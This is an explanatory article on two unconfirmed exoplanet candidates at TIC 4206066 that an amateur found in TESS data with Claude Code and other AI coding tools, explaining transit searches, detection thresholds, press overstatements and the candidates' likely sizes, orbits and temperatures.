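# The two exoplanet candidates at TIC 4206066 found by Pavlo Rabtsevych with Claude Code

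## What was found, by whom, and how do astronomers find planets this way?

TIC 4206066 is a star slightly smaller than the Sun, about 116 light-years from Earth. In September 2026 Pavlo Rabtsevych, an amateur with no training in astronomy, searched public data from a NASA space telescope using Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, and other AI tools. He found that the star dims very slightly every 3.18 days. He also found a less convincing pattern of dips every 11.13 days. Each pattern could come from a different exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system) passing in front of the star. As of early December 2026 nobody has confirmed either planet. Astronomers call unconfirmed signals like these candidates, but some press coverage left out that word.

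### Who found it, and when

The fullest press account is Wright's (2026) article for the technology site Gizmodo, *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?*, which spells Rabtsevych's name "Pavel Rabtsevich". Rabtsevych is a 28-year-old product manager who lives in Spain. He had no telescope but subscribed to several AI tools. He told Gizmodo that a couple of years ago his job involved building spreadsheets and working through data sets, so he was used to large tables of numbers, though he was unfamiliar with astronomy.

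The sequence, briefly:

- **September 2026.** Rabtsevych had the AI tools look for dips in measurements of more than 126,000 stars, then ran dozens of tests on one of them. By his account the whole thing took about two weeks.
- **7 October.** He announced the result on X: "I think I found a planet nobody knew existed." The Hungarian computing site PCWPlus reproduced the post in PCWPlus' *A Claude Code segítségével felfedezhettek egy új bolygót*. That same week he published the times at which the star ought to dim in November.
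- **9 October.** Gizmodo ran Wright's article. French and Hungarian technology sites picked up the story over the next five days.
- **31 October to 26 November.** These were the dates planned for the telescope's next look at the star.

### How the telescope sees a planet

The data came from TESS, the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite, which NASA launched in 2018 and MIT operates. According to Macdonald in *NASA's exoplanet mission accidentally discovers a world* (2026), its sole purpose was to watch nearby stars for the tiny dips in brightness that planets cause when they pass in front.

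TESS observes one strip of the sky, called a sector, for about 27 days and then moves on to the next. Thirteen sectors take about a year, and the MIT website that hosts MIT's *TESS Input Catalog* groups the early ones that way, with sectors 1 to 13 as Year 1 and 14 to 26 as Year 2. The name "TIC 4206066" is just the star's entry number in that catalogue and is unrelated to whether it has planets. TESS returns to much of the sky in later years, so after Rabtsevych noticed the star in the newest batch of data, he could look it up in data from 2018 and 2020.

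For each star, software adds up the light in a small patch of pixels in each image. The resulting record of brightness over time is called a light curve, and the interval between measurements is called the cadence. TESS measures selected stars every two minutes, which gives roughly 19,000 data points per sector. For everything else, astronomers use the full images, which TESS took every 30 minutes at first, then every 10 minutes, and now takes every 200 seconds. A light curve varies even when nothing crosses the star, because dark spots rotate in and out of view and the spacecraft introduces errors. Software therefore usually removes the slow changes before it searches for short dips.

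A transit occurs when a planet passes in front of its star. We only see one if the orbit is nearly edge-on to us, and most orbits aren't. The chance that a distant observer in a random direction could see Earth transit the Sun is about 1 in 215, which is the Sun's radius divided by the radius of Earth's orbit. A planet that transits does so once every orbit, at regular intervals equal to its orbital period.

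A single dip in a star's brightness could have many causes, so NASA tells its volunteer planet hunters that they need several dips plus other checks. Astronomers also can't calculate an orbital period from one dip. In a recent search of TESS data that produced about 10,000 candidates, researchers could calculate periods for the roughly 87% that had transited at least twice, according to Live Science's *Scientists identify 10,000 'impossible' exoplanet candidates*.

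Observing a star for 27 days favours finding planets on short orbits. In that time, a planet with a 3.18-day period transits eight or nine times, one with an 11.13-day period two or three times, and one with a one-year period once at most. Having fewer transits may be part of why Rabtsevych finds the 11.13-day signal less convincing.

One well-measured transit time and the planet's period are enough to calculate all its other transits. Astronomers call that pair of numbers an ephemeris. For a known giant planet, the entry *TOI-4201 b (Exoplanet, Confirmed)* in the Czech observers' database var.astro.cz gives it as 2458470.9619 + 3.5819194 × E. The first number is the date of one transit in astronomers' running day count, the second is the period in days, and E is the number of orbits since that transit. A large enough E gives the time of a transit years ahead. Rabtsevych's list of times for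 November comes from the same kind of calculation.

### What the depth of a dip gives away

The fraction of starlight that goes missing during a transit is the transit depth. From far away the star is a bright disc and the planet a dark one in front of it, so the depth is simply the ratio of their areas:

depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

Earth's radius is about 6,371 km and the Sun's about 695,700 km, a ratio of 1 to 109. The square of that ratio is 0.000084, so Earth blocks 84 parts per million (ppm) of the Sun's light when it passes in front of it. An astronomer in another star system with a telescope like TESS would have to detect a dip that small to find Earth.

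Big planets are far easier to detect. TOI-4201 b is 1.22 times as wide as Jupiter, and its star is 0.63 times as wide as the Sun. The formula gives a depth of just under 4%, and the Czech database lists 3.8%, about 450 times as deep as Earth's transit. Small planets are also easier to detect around small stars. Tripp (2026), in *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate*, measured a dip of 365 ppm for a possible planet 0.70 times Earth's size. That is more than four times as deep as Earth's transit, because the star is about a third as wide as the Sun.

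Astronomers measure the depth, look up the star's radius, and multiply that radius by the square root of the depth to get the planet's radius. Any error in the star's radius causes the same percentage error in the planet's, so if the star is really 10% wider than the catalogue value, the planet is also 10% wider than calculated. Rabtsevych's estimate that the 3.18-day candidate is a little over 1.4 times the size of Earth depends on the star's radius in the same way.

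The formula also assumes that all the measured light came from one star. TESS pixels are coarse and can blend the light of neighboring stars. Tripp's target, for example, has a companion star less than one pixel away. If the candidate orbits the main star, it is 0.70 times the size of Earth. If it orbits the fainter companion, it must block 1,089 ppm of that star's light and is 0.79 times the size of Earth. The depth also can't be used to determine the object's mass. A brown dwarf, an object too light to shine as a star, can be about as wide as Jupiter and dozens of times heavier.

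### From signal to planet

Most repeating dips turn out not to be planets. Wanderers, a volunteer project in which AI agents are meant to help check TESS signals, searched 1,998 stars in a pilot and found 23 strong repeating signals. By 30 November 2026 it had ruled out all of them. A common cause of such dips is an eclipsing binary, a pair of stars that pass in front of each other. Astronomers use the term "false positive" for a signal that looks like a transit but has another cause.

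A signal that survives the basic checks becomes a candidate. NASA defines an exoplanet candidate as a signal that is likely to be a planet but needs follow-up observations from other telescopes. That likelihood ranges from close to even to nearly certain, so it is safer to take "candidate" to mean that a planet could explain the signal but nobody has shown that one does.

The next step up is a validated planet. To validate one, researchers calculate the probability that something other than a planet around the target star produced the signal, and they usually want it below about 1%. Tripp, an independent researcher in Salt Lake City, has not met that threshold for a candidate at GJ 774. The dips there recur in eight sectors between 2019 and 2026. Tripp used the data up to 2023 to predict when the dips should occur in 2026, and they appeared at those times. None of 105 scrambled versions of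 the 2026 data had a dip as deep. Further tests excluded several kinds of eclipsing binary, but the false-positive probability was still 26% because the planet might orbit the companion star, and Tripp states that the candidate is not validated. Rabtsevych's case also relies partly on dips that recur on schedule across several years of data, which is good evidence that a signal is real but doesn't establish its cause.

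Astronomers confirm a planet with independent evidence, usually a measurement of its mass. An orbiting planet tugs its star back and forth, and a spectrograph on a large telescope can measure that motion. The team that found the 10,000 candidates confirmed one of them this way, using a 6.5-metre Magellan telescope in Chile. It is a "hot Jupiter", a giant planet very close to its star. The limited time available on such telescopes restricts how many candidates can be confirmed. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute told Gizmodo that there are many candidates, few telescopes, and many other astronomers who want the same nights.

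Catalogues use the word "confirmed" more loosely. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TIC 206466666 Overview* lists a "Confirmed Planet" 2.15 times the size of Earth that came from RAVEN, an automated search of TESS data that validates planets statistically. The running totals therefore include both planets with measured masses and planets that are only very likely to be real. According to IPAC's *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!*, TESS data have now yielded 1,000 of the 6,445 planets counted this way.

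### What the headlines got wrong

TIC 4206066 has two candidates and no validated or confirmed planets. In the headline of *Depuis son bureau avec l'aide de l'IA, ce chercheur indépendant*, published on the French site Journal du Geek on 14 October, Carballeda (2026) wrote that the researcher "vient de découvrir une nouvelle planète" (has just discovered a new planet). This was wrong, and there has been no confirmation since. Three days earlier, on the same site, Coirault (2026) was more careful in *Grâce à Claude Code, cet internaute affirme avoir trouvé «une planète»*, presenting the planet as Rabtsevych's claim and using the phrase "exoplanète candidate" in the summary.

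Coirault also wrote that NASA had agreed to give Rabtsevych an observing slot on TESS. According to Wright, Rabtsevych sent his request to MIT and asked for the star to be observed the next time the telescope's schedule reached that part of the sky. Approval means only that somebody thought the star was worth measuring, so it shouldn't be mistaken for an endorsement.

PCWPlus was more careful. Its headline translates as "may have discovered", and the article warns that the find is not yet official. Wright phrased the headline as a question and quoted Rabtsevych's own caution, but made a different mistake by writing that a NASA AI model had identified around 7,000 exoplanets. NASA says the model, ExoMiner++, identified 7,000 candidates. Fewer than 7,000 exoplanets have been confirmed so far by all methods combined.

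### What a coding agent does

The dips in TIC 4206066's brightness were recorded in tables of measurements, and no text that existed when the chatbot's model was trained described them. A chatbot answering from memory therefore could not have found them.

A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, analyzes the tables by writing a program, running it, reading the output or error message, then changing the program and running it again. The program finds any dip by calculation rather than from the model's memory, so another person can rerun the code and check whether they get the same result. Rabtsevych used both agents, along with Jev, a tool from the company TypeSafe.

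In Ballyhoura Observatory's *My ideas on Generative AI use in Astronomy*, an amateur astronomer describes needing about 50 prompts, some to experiment and some to fix errors, before AI-written code turned the observatory's own images into a transit plot of a known planet. The amateur expects AI to speed up astronomy by building tools rather than by "understanding" the data, which seems a fair description of what coding agents do in a planet search.

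A program can also run without error messages and still give wrong results. The step that flattens a light curve, for instance, can erase a real transit or add a dip that wasn't in the starlight. One check is whether the program finds planets that are already in the catalogues. Kevin Bond, an OpenAI engineer and amateur astronomer, had Codex compare published search methods, combine them into one program and revise it over repeated tests, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星”* (2026). The program flagged more than 200 signals among about 100,000 stars observed by NASA's earlier Kepler telescope. Ten came from planets that astronomers had already confirmed, which Bond took as a sign that the program could pick out the right kind of dip.

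## How did Rabtsevych and the AI tools search 126,000 stars?

Rabtsevych gave Jev, Claude Code and Codex a public set of star measurements and asked them to look for repeated dimming. He narrowed the list of stars over several rounds and settled on TIC 4206066. Wright names the data and the tools but doesn't give the search method or the signal strength a star needed to stay on the list. Most transit searches work in much the same way, so we can still describe what the agents' programs probably did and calculate how strong a signal should be to be taken seriously.

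### The data

The measurements came from Sector 98, which TESS observed from November 2025 to early January 2026. Those dates span at least a month, but the estimates below assume the usual 27 days. This is the cautious assumption, because a longer run would contain more transits and make the search easier.

According to Rabtsevych, the set covered more than 126,000 stars. TESS takes two-minute measurements of at most roughly 20,000 stars per sector, so the great majority of these light curves must have come from the full images, which provide one measurement every 200 seconds. At that rate, a 27-day light curve has about 11,700 points, and 126,000 such light curves have about 1.5 billion points in total. Each dip in the 3.18-day signal lasts about two hours, according to PCWPlus, or about 36 points.

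The agents almost certainly wrote a program to scan the light curves. A person who looked at each one for a minute would need 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and 1.5 billion numbers are far too many to paste into a chatbot. Hardegree-Ullman, the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute researcher, expects people to keep using AI to "string together publicly available code" for searches and basic checks.

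Rabtsevych told Wright that he couldn't have processed so much data without the tools. That is believable, but professionals also use software to go through light curves. Roth, Hartman and colleagues (2026), for instance, used machine learning in the search that found about 10,000 new TESS candidates. Rabtsevych lacked search software and the training to write it, and the agents made up for both.

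The two weeks Rabtsevych reported include his later tests of TIC 4206066. Computing probably did not take up most of that time.

### How a transit search works

A search program usually starts by flattening the light curve, because a spotted star can brighten and fade by 1% as it rotates, 50 times the depth of a 200 ppm dip. One common method is to divide each measurement by the median of all the measurements within half a day on either side. A two-hour dip fills only a twelfth of that one-day window, so it hardly changes the median and stays in the flattened light curve. With a three-hour window, the dip would fill most of the window and the program would erase it.

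The program then picks a trial period and "folds" the light curve by cutting it into pieces one period long and laying them on top of each other. The dips line up only if the trial period is very close to the true one. Otherwise they spread out and average away. If the true period is 3.18 days and the program tries 3.19, the error is 14 minutes per orbit, which adds up to 115 minutes after eight orbits, nearly the length of a two-hour dip. Search programs therefore try thousands of periods for every star.

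At each trial period the program looks for the best-fitting box, a flat line with one rectangular notch in it. It slides the notch along the folded curve and tries several widths. The depth of the notch is the difference between the average brightness outside it and the average inside it. Kovács, Zucker and Mazeh published this method in 2002, and astronomers call it box least squares. "Least squares" refers to the scoring: the program subtracts the box from the data, squares whatever is left over and adds up the squares. The best box leaves the smallest total. Compared with a plain flat line, a box lowers the total by

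N × depth² × r × (1 − r)

where N is the number of measurements and r is the fraction of them inside the notch. A deep notch scores well, but so does a shallow one that contains a lot of measurements, which is how the method can find dips too faint to see by eye. A real transit has sloping sides and a slightly rounded floor. In noisy data the difference hardly matters, and a box is much quicker to compute.

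A hobby project, humancto's *Live Results from NASA TESS Data*, gives an idea of the size of the job. Its program tries 15,000 periods per star, divides each folded curve into 200 bins and checks for notches of 8 widths, for a total of 24 million tests per star. The project covers only 200 stars, all of which already had candidates, but the same search of 126,000 stars would take about 3 trillion tests. Each test takes only a little arithmetic, so a well-written program on a good desktop computer could probably finish in days.

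The program then ranks the stars by signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how far the dip stands out from random variation, and discards obvious false positives. humancto requires at least two transits and compares every hit with the NASA Exoplanet Archive to exclude known planets. Another common check, which Tripp used for the candidate at GJ 774, compares the depths of the odd-numbered and even-numbered dips. If they differ, the likely cause is two stars that alternately eclipse each other.

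Neither Wright nor PCWPlus mentions whether Rabtsevych's search included the flattening, box least squares, the signal-to-noise ranking or the odd-even check. He asked the tools for repeating dips, narrowed the list repeatedly and found a period, so he must have had some way of measuring it. Box least squares is the obvious method, and any coding agent would know it. The other steps are also standard practice, and it would be surprising if the agents had skipped the flattening in particular.

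### How strong is a 200 ppm dip?

Astronomers can estimate the signal-to-noise ratio with a short formula:

signal-to-noise = (depth / noise in one hour) × √(hours in transit)

The noise in one hour is the typical error in the star's average brightness over an hour. The square root is there because random errors partly cancel when averaged, so four times as many hours of data halve the error.

Take a dip of 200 ppm, an hourly noise of 150 ppm and eight transits of two hours each. These inputs are illustrative, and the noise in particular is an assumption, not a measurement of TIC 4206066. The depth is about what a planet 1.4 times the size of Earth would block if its star were a tenth narrower than the Sun. Eight two-hour transits make 16 hours, and the square root of 16 is 4:

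(200 / 150) × 4 ≈ 5.3

humancto writes the formula with single measurements instead of hours, as depth / (scatter / √N), where N is now the number of measurements in transit. With 18 measurements per hour, an hourly noise of 150 ppm corresponds to a scatter of about 640 ppm from one measurement to the next. That is more than three times the depth of the dip, so nobody would notice the dip in the raw points. But 288 measurements fall within the eight transits, and the error in their average is only about 38 ppm. Dividing 200 by 38 gives 5.3 again.

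The formula shows why small planets are hard to find. A planet half as wide blocks a quarter as much light, so its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as high, and it takes 16 times as many transits to reach the same ratio as the larger planet.

The data for the real star may well be less noisy than in the example. TIC 4206066 is fairly close, at 116 light-years, so it should appear bright in TESS data, and bright stars generally have less noise. If the hourly noise were 75 ppm, the same dips would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.7. That would fit better with Wright's description of the measurements as "unmistakable", which is too strong a word for a ratio of 5.3. But spots and flares can make even a bright star noisy.

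The 11.13-day signal is at a disadvantage at any noise level because it has only two or three transits in a sector. With the inputs from the example, two transits would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.7 and three would give 3.3. Transits last longer on wider orbits, which helps a little, but a signal that weak would be easy to miss in a single sector. To stand out as well as the 3.18-day signal, it would need deeper dips, or the program would have to combine several sectors.

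### Why 5 isn't enough

A blind search of 126,000 stars involves billions of tries, so some will reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 by chance. If the noise is purely random, a given box will score that high only about once in 3.5 million tries. That would be enough to settle whether a dip was real if the search covered only one star and one known period.

The 24 million boxes per star in humancto's grid mostly overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 24 million separate chances. At a period of 3.18 days, a two-hour dip has 38 positions that don't overlap, and the repeated dips stay roughly aligned unless the trial period changes by about 0.01 days. Repeating that count for all periods between 1 and 13.5 days gives an estimate of about 50,000 separate chances per star for two-hour dips, or about 6 billion for 126,000 stars.

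| Signal-to-noise threshold | Odds of reaching it by luck, per try | Lucky signals expected among 126,000 stars |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | about 200,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1,800 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | about 6 |
| 7 | 1 in 780 billion | less than 0.01 |

So if the illustrative 5.3 were right and Rabtsevych had only the Sector 98 data, TIC 4206066 would be one of several hundred stars with an equally good signal, and quite possibly nothing would be orbiting it. At 7 or above, luck is no longer a serious explanation. The count of 50,000 chances per star is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Even with ten times as many, a threshold of 7 would let through one lucky signal in about twelve searches of this size.

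humancto uses a threshold of 6, which is fine for 200 stars and a bit low for 126,000. The team behind NASA's Kepler telescope, which had a similar number of stars to search, chose 7.1.

A high threshold also excludes real planets. With the noise in the example and eight transits, a dip has to be about 260 ppm deep to reach a threshold of 7. Around a star a tenth narrower than the Sun, a planet would have to be nearly 1.6 times the size of Earth to cause that dip. A program with that threshold would have missed a planet 1.4 times the size of Earth in a single sector of data. Anyone looking for small planets has to either accept a longer list with more false detections or add more data.

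NASA's standard search software detected Tripp's candidate by combining data from several sectors, and scored the signal 7.95 on its own version of the signal-to-noise scale. Tripp points out that as observations accumulate, signals that were too weak for earlier searches cross the threshold. The candidate was still missing from the official list of TESS objects of interest, so a signal can pass NASA's automated search without anyone following it up. Something similar may have happened at TIC 4206066. Rabtsevych wrote in his X thread that the planet had been "hiding in NASA telescope data for seven years", which would not be strange if the planet exists. Three sectors with eight transits each would raise the signal-to-noise ratio in the example from 5.3 to 9.2.

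The table underestimates false alarms because real noise isn't purely random. Stray light and small movements of the spacecraft produce errors that last for hours, about as long as a transit, and these get high scores more often than random noise does. Eclipsing binaries also cause false alarms, and no threshold removes them because their signals are real and often very strong. If strong signals that aren't planets were as common as in the Wanderers pilot, 126,000 stars would produce about 1,450 of them. Kevin Bond's program flagged Kepler stars at a much lower rate, which would give roughly 250. The two projects used different stars and filters, so these numbers are rough, but Rabtsevych's first list could easily have had hundreds of entries.

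A researcher can estimate the chance of a false alarm by scrambling the data and counting how often a dip still appears, rather than relying on theoretical odds. From 105 scrambled versions of the GJ 774 data, Tripp puts the probability of a false alarm for that star at under 3%, which is about as low as 105 attempts can show. That rate would be far too high for filtering a big search, because 3% of 126,000 stars is nearly 3,800. It is low enough for Tripp because the 2026 data played no part in choosing the star, so there was only one star and one schedule to test. Noise in one year's data is unlikely to produce dips on a schedule found in another year's, so the 2018 and 2020 measurements of TIC 4206066 could be used for the same kind of test, provided that Rabtsevych picked the star from Sector 98 alone.

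### Did the rounds of checking help?

Rabtsevych told Wright that he didn't accept the models' first answers. He pushed them "round after round" to improve their methods and checked the results against other models. Wright doesn't say how many rounds there were or how many stars remained after each one.

Revising a search program is sensible because first versions have bugs, but each new version is also another opportunity to find a signal by chance. Someone who keeps changing the method until a nice signal appears will eventually get one. Ten quite different versions, each with a threshold of 6, could turn up as many as 60 chance signals instead of 6. This wouldn't matter much if Rabtsevych mostly used the rounds to remove doubtful stars, but if he also used them to find new ones, he should have raised the threshold.

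Checking one model against another helps catch programming errors. If Codex writes its own program and gets the same 3.18-day period as Claude Code, that period is much less likely to be the result of a bug. But the tools all started from the same measurements, so a flaw in those would affect every result. For example, light from a neighboring star in the same pixels would produce the same dip in every program. The models may also have used the same public code, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

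Having an outside astronomer repeat the search is a stronger check. According to 凤凰网, an astronomer at the SETI Institute independently reran Bond's search and found the same two signals Bond had singled out. Wright reports no comparable check for TIC 4206066.

### Who found it?

By Rabtsevych's own account, the work divided up roughly like this:

| Step | Rabtsevych | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the search | Planned it and supplied the data | – |
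| Scanning 126,000 stars | Told the tools what to look for | Jev, Claude Code and Codex |
| Improving the methods | Kept asking for better ones | Revised their own methods |
| Checking the results | Compared one model's results with another's | Supplied the results to compare |
| Narrowing the list | Judged which signals were strong enough and chose what to keep | – |
| 74 later tests on the star | Decided which tests to run | Claude Code |
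| Asking for new observations | Sent the report to MIT | – |

Wright credits only Claude Code with a step of its own, and that step came after the search. Neither Wright nor PCWPlus says whether Claude Code, Codex or Jev first flagged TIC 4206066.

The press mostly gave the credit to Claude. Coirault wrote that Rabtsevych identified the candidate thanks to Anthropic's agent. PCWPlus went further and suggested that if the November data support the find, it should count as another discovery by Claude, alongside a previously unknown enzyme system. This is odd, because PCWPlus also reports that Rabtsevych noticed the dimming star first and then used AI to check his idea. Wright reports that the tools did the scanning from the start. His account is more likely to be right, since he quotes Rabtsevych directly, while PCWPlus was summarizing a Cybernews article.

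There is a decent argument for crediting the AI. A program picked one star out of 126,000, and no human could have done that by eye in two weeks. Rabtsevych has no training in astronomy, and he describes asking the models to improve "their own methods", which suggests that the technical ideas came largely from the models. When he judged whether a signal was strong enough, he may have relied on the models' explanations of signal strength.

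"He found it with Claude Code, Codex and Jev" fits Rabtsevych's account better than "Claude found it". None of the tools decided to look for planets, chose which signal to pursue or asked MIT for more data. An astronomer who finds a planet with a colleague's software still gets the credit for finding it. However, the only evidence for this division of labour is Rabtsevych's own description. A full record of his prompts and the agents' code would show how many of the decisions were his and which tool flagged the star first.

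## What would the star and its two possible planets be like?

If a planet causes the 3.18-day dips, it is about 1.4 times as wide as Earth, orbits roughly 6 million km from its star and is far too hot for liquid water. The second candidate, if it exists, orbits a little more than twice as far from the star, and the press coverage doesn't give its size. Nearly everything else depends on what kind of star TIC 4206066 is, which the coverage describes only vaguely.

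### The star

Wright describes the star as "a little smaller" than the Sun and puts it 116 light-years away. None of the press reports mentions whether it has a companion or gives its radius, mass, temperature or brightness. The TESS Input Catalog lists estimates of such properties for most nearby stars, so Rabtsevych presumably had a radius to use. Without his numbers, we can only repeat the calculations for two real stars, whose results probably fall on either side of the right answer.

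The larger star, TOI-4069, is 0.93 times as wide as the Sun and has a surface temperature of 5,366 K, according to the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-4069 Overview*. The smaller star, TOI-4405, is 0.69 times as wide as the Sun and has a surface temperature of 4,361 K, according to the archive's *TOI-4405 Overview*. The Sun's surface temperature is about 5,770 K. Neither star is connected with TIC 4206066. The calculations below use masses of 0.93 and 0.69 Suns because, for ordinary stars a bit smaller than the Sun, mass and radius are roughly equal when both are measured relative to the Sun's.

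"A little smaller" sounds more like TOI-4069 than TOI-4405, but the star's magnitude, which anyone can look up, would be a better guide. TOI-4069 has a visual magnitude of 13.8 (lower numbers are brighter) at a distance of about 1,430 light-years. TIC 4206066 is 12 times closer, so if it were identical it would look about 150 times brighter, at magnitude 8.3. A star like TOI-4405 gives off only a quarter as much light, so it would be closer to magnitude 10. Either would be too faint for the naked eye but easy to see with a small telescope.

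### How big is the 3.18-day candidate?

Wright's "1.4 times bigger than Earth" could refer to width or volume. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Claude Code помог найти возможную экзопланету в архиве NASA*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, specifies that the planet's radius is 1.4 times Earth's, which would give it about 2.7 times Earth's volume.

With Earth and the Sun as units, the depth formula becomes

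planet radius in Earths = star radius in Suns × √(depth in ppm / 84)

The press reports don't give the depth of the dips, so we can't independently derive the figure of 1.4 times Earth's width. We can only calculate how deep the dips would be for a planet of that size. It would block 190 ppm of the light of a star like TOI-4069, or 345 ppm if the star were like TOI-4405. An error about the star would greatly change the planet's estimated size. If the dips are 190 ppm deep and the star is like TOI-4405, the smaller of the two, the planet is only 1.04 times as wide as Earth.

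Such revisions happen, though they are usually smaller. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-206 Overview* lists the same planet at 1.53 ± 0.10 times Earth's radius as a candidate and 1.30 ± 0.05 in a later published value. The change reduced its estimated volume by almost 40%. The candidate's transit depth was uncertain by about 6%, which contributes only about 3% to the uncertainty in the radius because the radius is proportional to the square root of the depth. The listed uncertainty in the radius was nearly 7%, so most of it probably came from uncertainty about the star.

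### Orbit and transit length

Kepler's third law gives the size of the orbit from the period:

a³ = M × P²

Here a is the orbital distance in astronomical units (au, the distance between Earth and the Sun), M is the star's mass in Suns and P is the period in years. A period of 3.18 days is 0.00871 years. With a mass of 0.93, a³ is 0.0000705 and a is 0.041 au, or 6.2 million km. With a mass of 0.69, a is 0.037 au, or 5.6 million km. The orbit is only a tenth smaller for a star with a quarter less mass because a depends on the cube root of M. With either mass, the planet would be about a tenth as far from its star as Mercury is from the Sun, and the star would look about 20 times as wide in its sky as the Sun does in ours.

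The orbit also determines how long a transit can last. In one period the planet travels 2πa, and to cross the middle of the star it has to travel the star's width, 2R. The longest possible transit is therefore

P × R / (πa)

if we ignore the planet's own width, which adds a minute or two. This comes to 2.5 hours for the larger star and 2.1 hours for the smaller one. A planet that crosses above or below the middle has a shorter path and a shorter transit.

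Darth Sahara and PCWPlus both report dips of about two hours, which is possible for either star. On the larger one, the planet would have to cross the disc about 60% of the way from its centre to its edge. This would not be unusual, since the average duration over all possible paths across that star is 2.0 hours. On the smaller star, the planet would cross fairly near the middle. An ordinary planet on a circular orbit around a star like this could not cause five-hour dips, so the reported duration passes a real but easy test.

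### Is 1,000 °F right?

Wright reports that Rabtsevych predicts a surface temperature of around 1,000 °F, which is 811 K. The usual way to estimate this is to calculate the equilibrium temperature, at which a planet radiates as much heat as it absorbs. It absorbs starlight over the area of a disc but radiates from a whole sphere, which has four times the area. If it reflects nothing and spreads the heat evenly, the balance is

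planet temperature = star temperature × √(R / 2a)

For the larger star, the orbital distance is 9.55 times the star's radius, and the formula gives a temperature of 1,228 K, or 1,750 °F. For the smaller star, it gives 903 K, or about 1,170 °F. Both are hotter than the reported 1,000 °F. To get that figure, the star would have to be something like 0.6 times as wide as the Sun with a surface at 4,100 K, which is hard to describe as only "a little smaller" than the Sun.

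The most likely explanation is that Rabtsevych or the AI tools calculated the temperature for a planet that reflects some of the light. The TOI-206 listing suggests where this assumption could come from. When that planet was a candidate, it was listed as receiving 118 times as much starlight as Earth, which would heat it to 917 K if it reflected nothing. But its listed temperature was 840 K, which requires about 30% reflection. The published value of 910 K is close to the temperature with no reflection, so the 70 K difference comes mostly from a convention. Reflecting 30% of the light lowers any equilibrium temperature by 8.5%. For a planet orbiting a star like TOI-4405 every 3.18 days, that gives 1,030 °F, almost exactly what Wright reports. With the larger star, the same assumption gives 1,560 °F. To get down to 1,000 °F, the planet would have to reflect 81% of the light, more than the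 roughly three quarters reflected by Venus, which is covered in bright clouds.

The figure of about 1,000 degrees could also be a mistake. Around the larger star, the planet would be at 1,750 °F, which is 955 °C. Someone may have written down "about 1,000 degrees" and lost the unit, since people in Spain use Celsius and Gizmodo's readers mostly use Fahrenheit. Or the number may belong to the other candidate, which would be at 996 °F on an 11.13-day orbit around the larger star if it reflected no light. Because the figure could have arisen in several ways, it isn't strong evidence about the star. A smaller, cooler star with 30% reflection is still the best guess because it doesn't require a mistake in the temperature, though "a little smaller" may be the wrong description of a star with a third of the Sun's volume.

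Equilibrium temperature can also differ greatly from surface temperature. Venus has an equilibrium temperature of about −50 °F, but its surface is near 870 °F because the atmosphere traps heat. A planet this close to its star would almost certainly always keep the same side facing it. Without an atmosphere to spread the heat, the spot directly under the star would be 1,840 °F for the smaller star and about 2,670 °F for the larger one, and the night side would be far below freezing. Lead melts at 621 °F, so Wright's comparison with melting lead holds for the day side.

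A planet's temperature depends on how bright its star is as well as how short its year is. Tripp's candidate at GJ 774 has a period of 4.2 days, only a day longer than the 3.18-day candidate's, but it orbits a small, dim red star. It receives 15 times as much starlight as Earth and has an equilibrium temperature of 548 K (527 °F). The 3.18-day candidate would receive between 110 and 380 times as much starlight as Earth.

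### The 11.13-day candidate

The second candidate's period is 3.5 times the first's, so by Kepler's third law its orbit is 2.3 times as wide, whatever the star's mass. The table lists the results for both candidates.

| | Star like TOI-4069 | Star like TOI-4405 |
|---|---|---|
| **3.18-day candidate** | | |
| Orbital distance | 0.041 au | 0.037 au |
| Longest transit | 2.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Temperature, no reflection | 1,750 °F | 1,170 °F |
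| Temperature, 30% reflected | 1,560 °F | 1,030 °F |
| **11.13-day candidate** | | |
| Orbital distance | 0.095 au | 0.086 au |
| Longest transit | 3.9 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Temperature, no reflection | 1,000 °F | 610 °F |
| Temperature, 30% reflected | 870 °F | 520 °F |

Wright gives no depth for this signal, so we can't calculate the planet's radius, but we can estimate a rough upper limit. The transits would be fewer but longer than the first candidate's, so the dips would have to be about 1.5 times as deep to produce an equally strong signal. A planet 1.7 times as wide as Earth would cause dips that deep. The planet is probably smaller than that if Rabtsevych finds this signal less convincing because it is weaker, but the limit doesn't hold if he has some other reason.

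If both planets exist, the two-hour transits fit the smaller star somewhat better. With the larger star, the first planet's path is so far off-centre that a second planet in the same plane, 2.3 times farther out, would miss the star. The two orbits would have to be tilted by at least 1.1 degrees relative to each other for us to see both planets transit. Such tilts are common enough in other systems that the larger star remains possible. With the smaller star, both planets could transit without any tilt between their orbits.

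The ratio of the periods is unusual. To the precision Wright gives, 11.13 is exactly 3.5 times 3.18. Some neighboring planets do have periods in simple ratios such as 2 to 1 or 3 to 2, because their gravity can keep them there, but this effect is very weak at 7 to 2. The ratio may well be a coincidence, since a random ratio would be this close to a whole or half number about 3% of the time. But a search program can also produce it by mistake, because seven orbits of the first candidate take as long as two of the second. If the program folds the light curve at 11.13 days without first removing the 3.18-day dips, one of those dips will fall at the same point in every second cycle, and the program will report a new dip about half as deep. Removing the 3.18-day dips and searching again would show whether this happened. None of the press reports mentions whether Rabtsevych did that.

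### Why a planet can look too small

Light from a neighboring star in the same pixels fills in part of the dip, so the planet looks smaller than it is. The correction is

true radius = measured radius × √(total light / light of the planet's star)

If a faint neighbor supplies 10% of the total light, the planet is only 5% wider than it looks. But if TIC 4206066 were two equally bright stars, the size estimate would rise from 1.4 to 2.0. The error would be larger still if the planet orbited the fainter of two unequal stars, although fainter stars are usually smaller, which would offset part of the error.

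A TESS pixel covers about 21 arcseconds of sky. At 116 light-years, that is about 750 au, or 25 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune, so a companion star could easily fit inside one pixel. Nearly half of Sun-like stars have a companion. NASA's standard light curves correct for neighbors that are already in the catalogue, but not for undetected ones.

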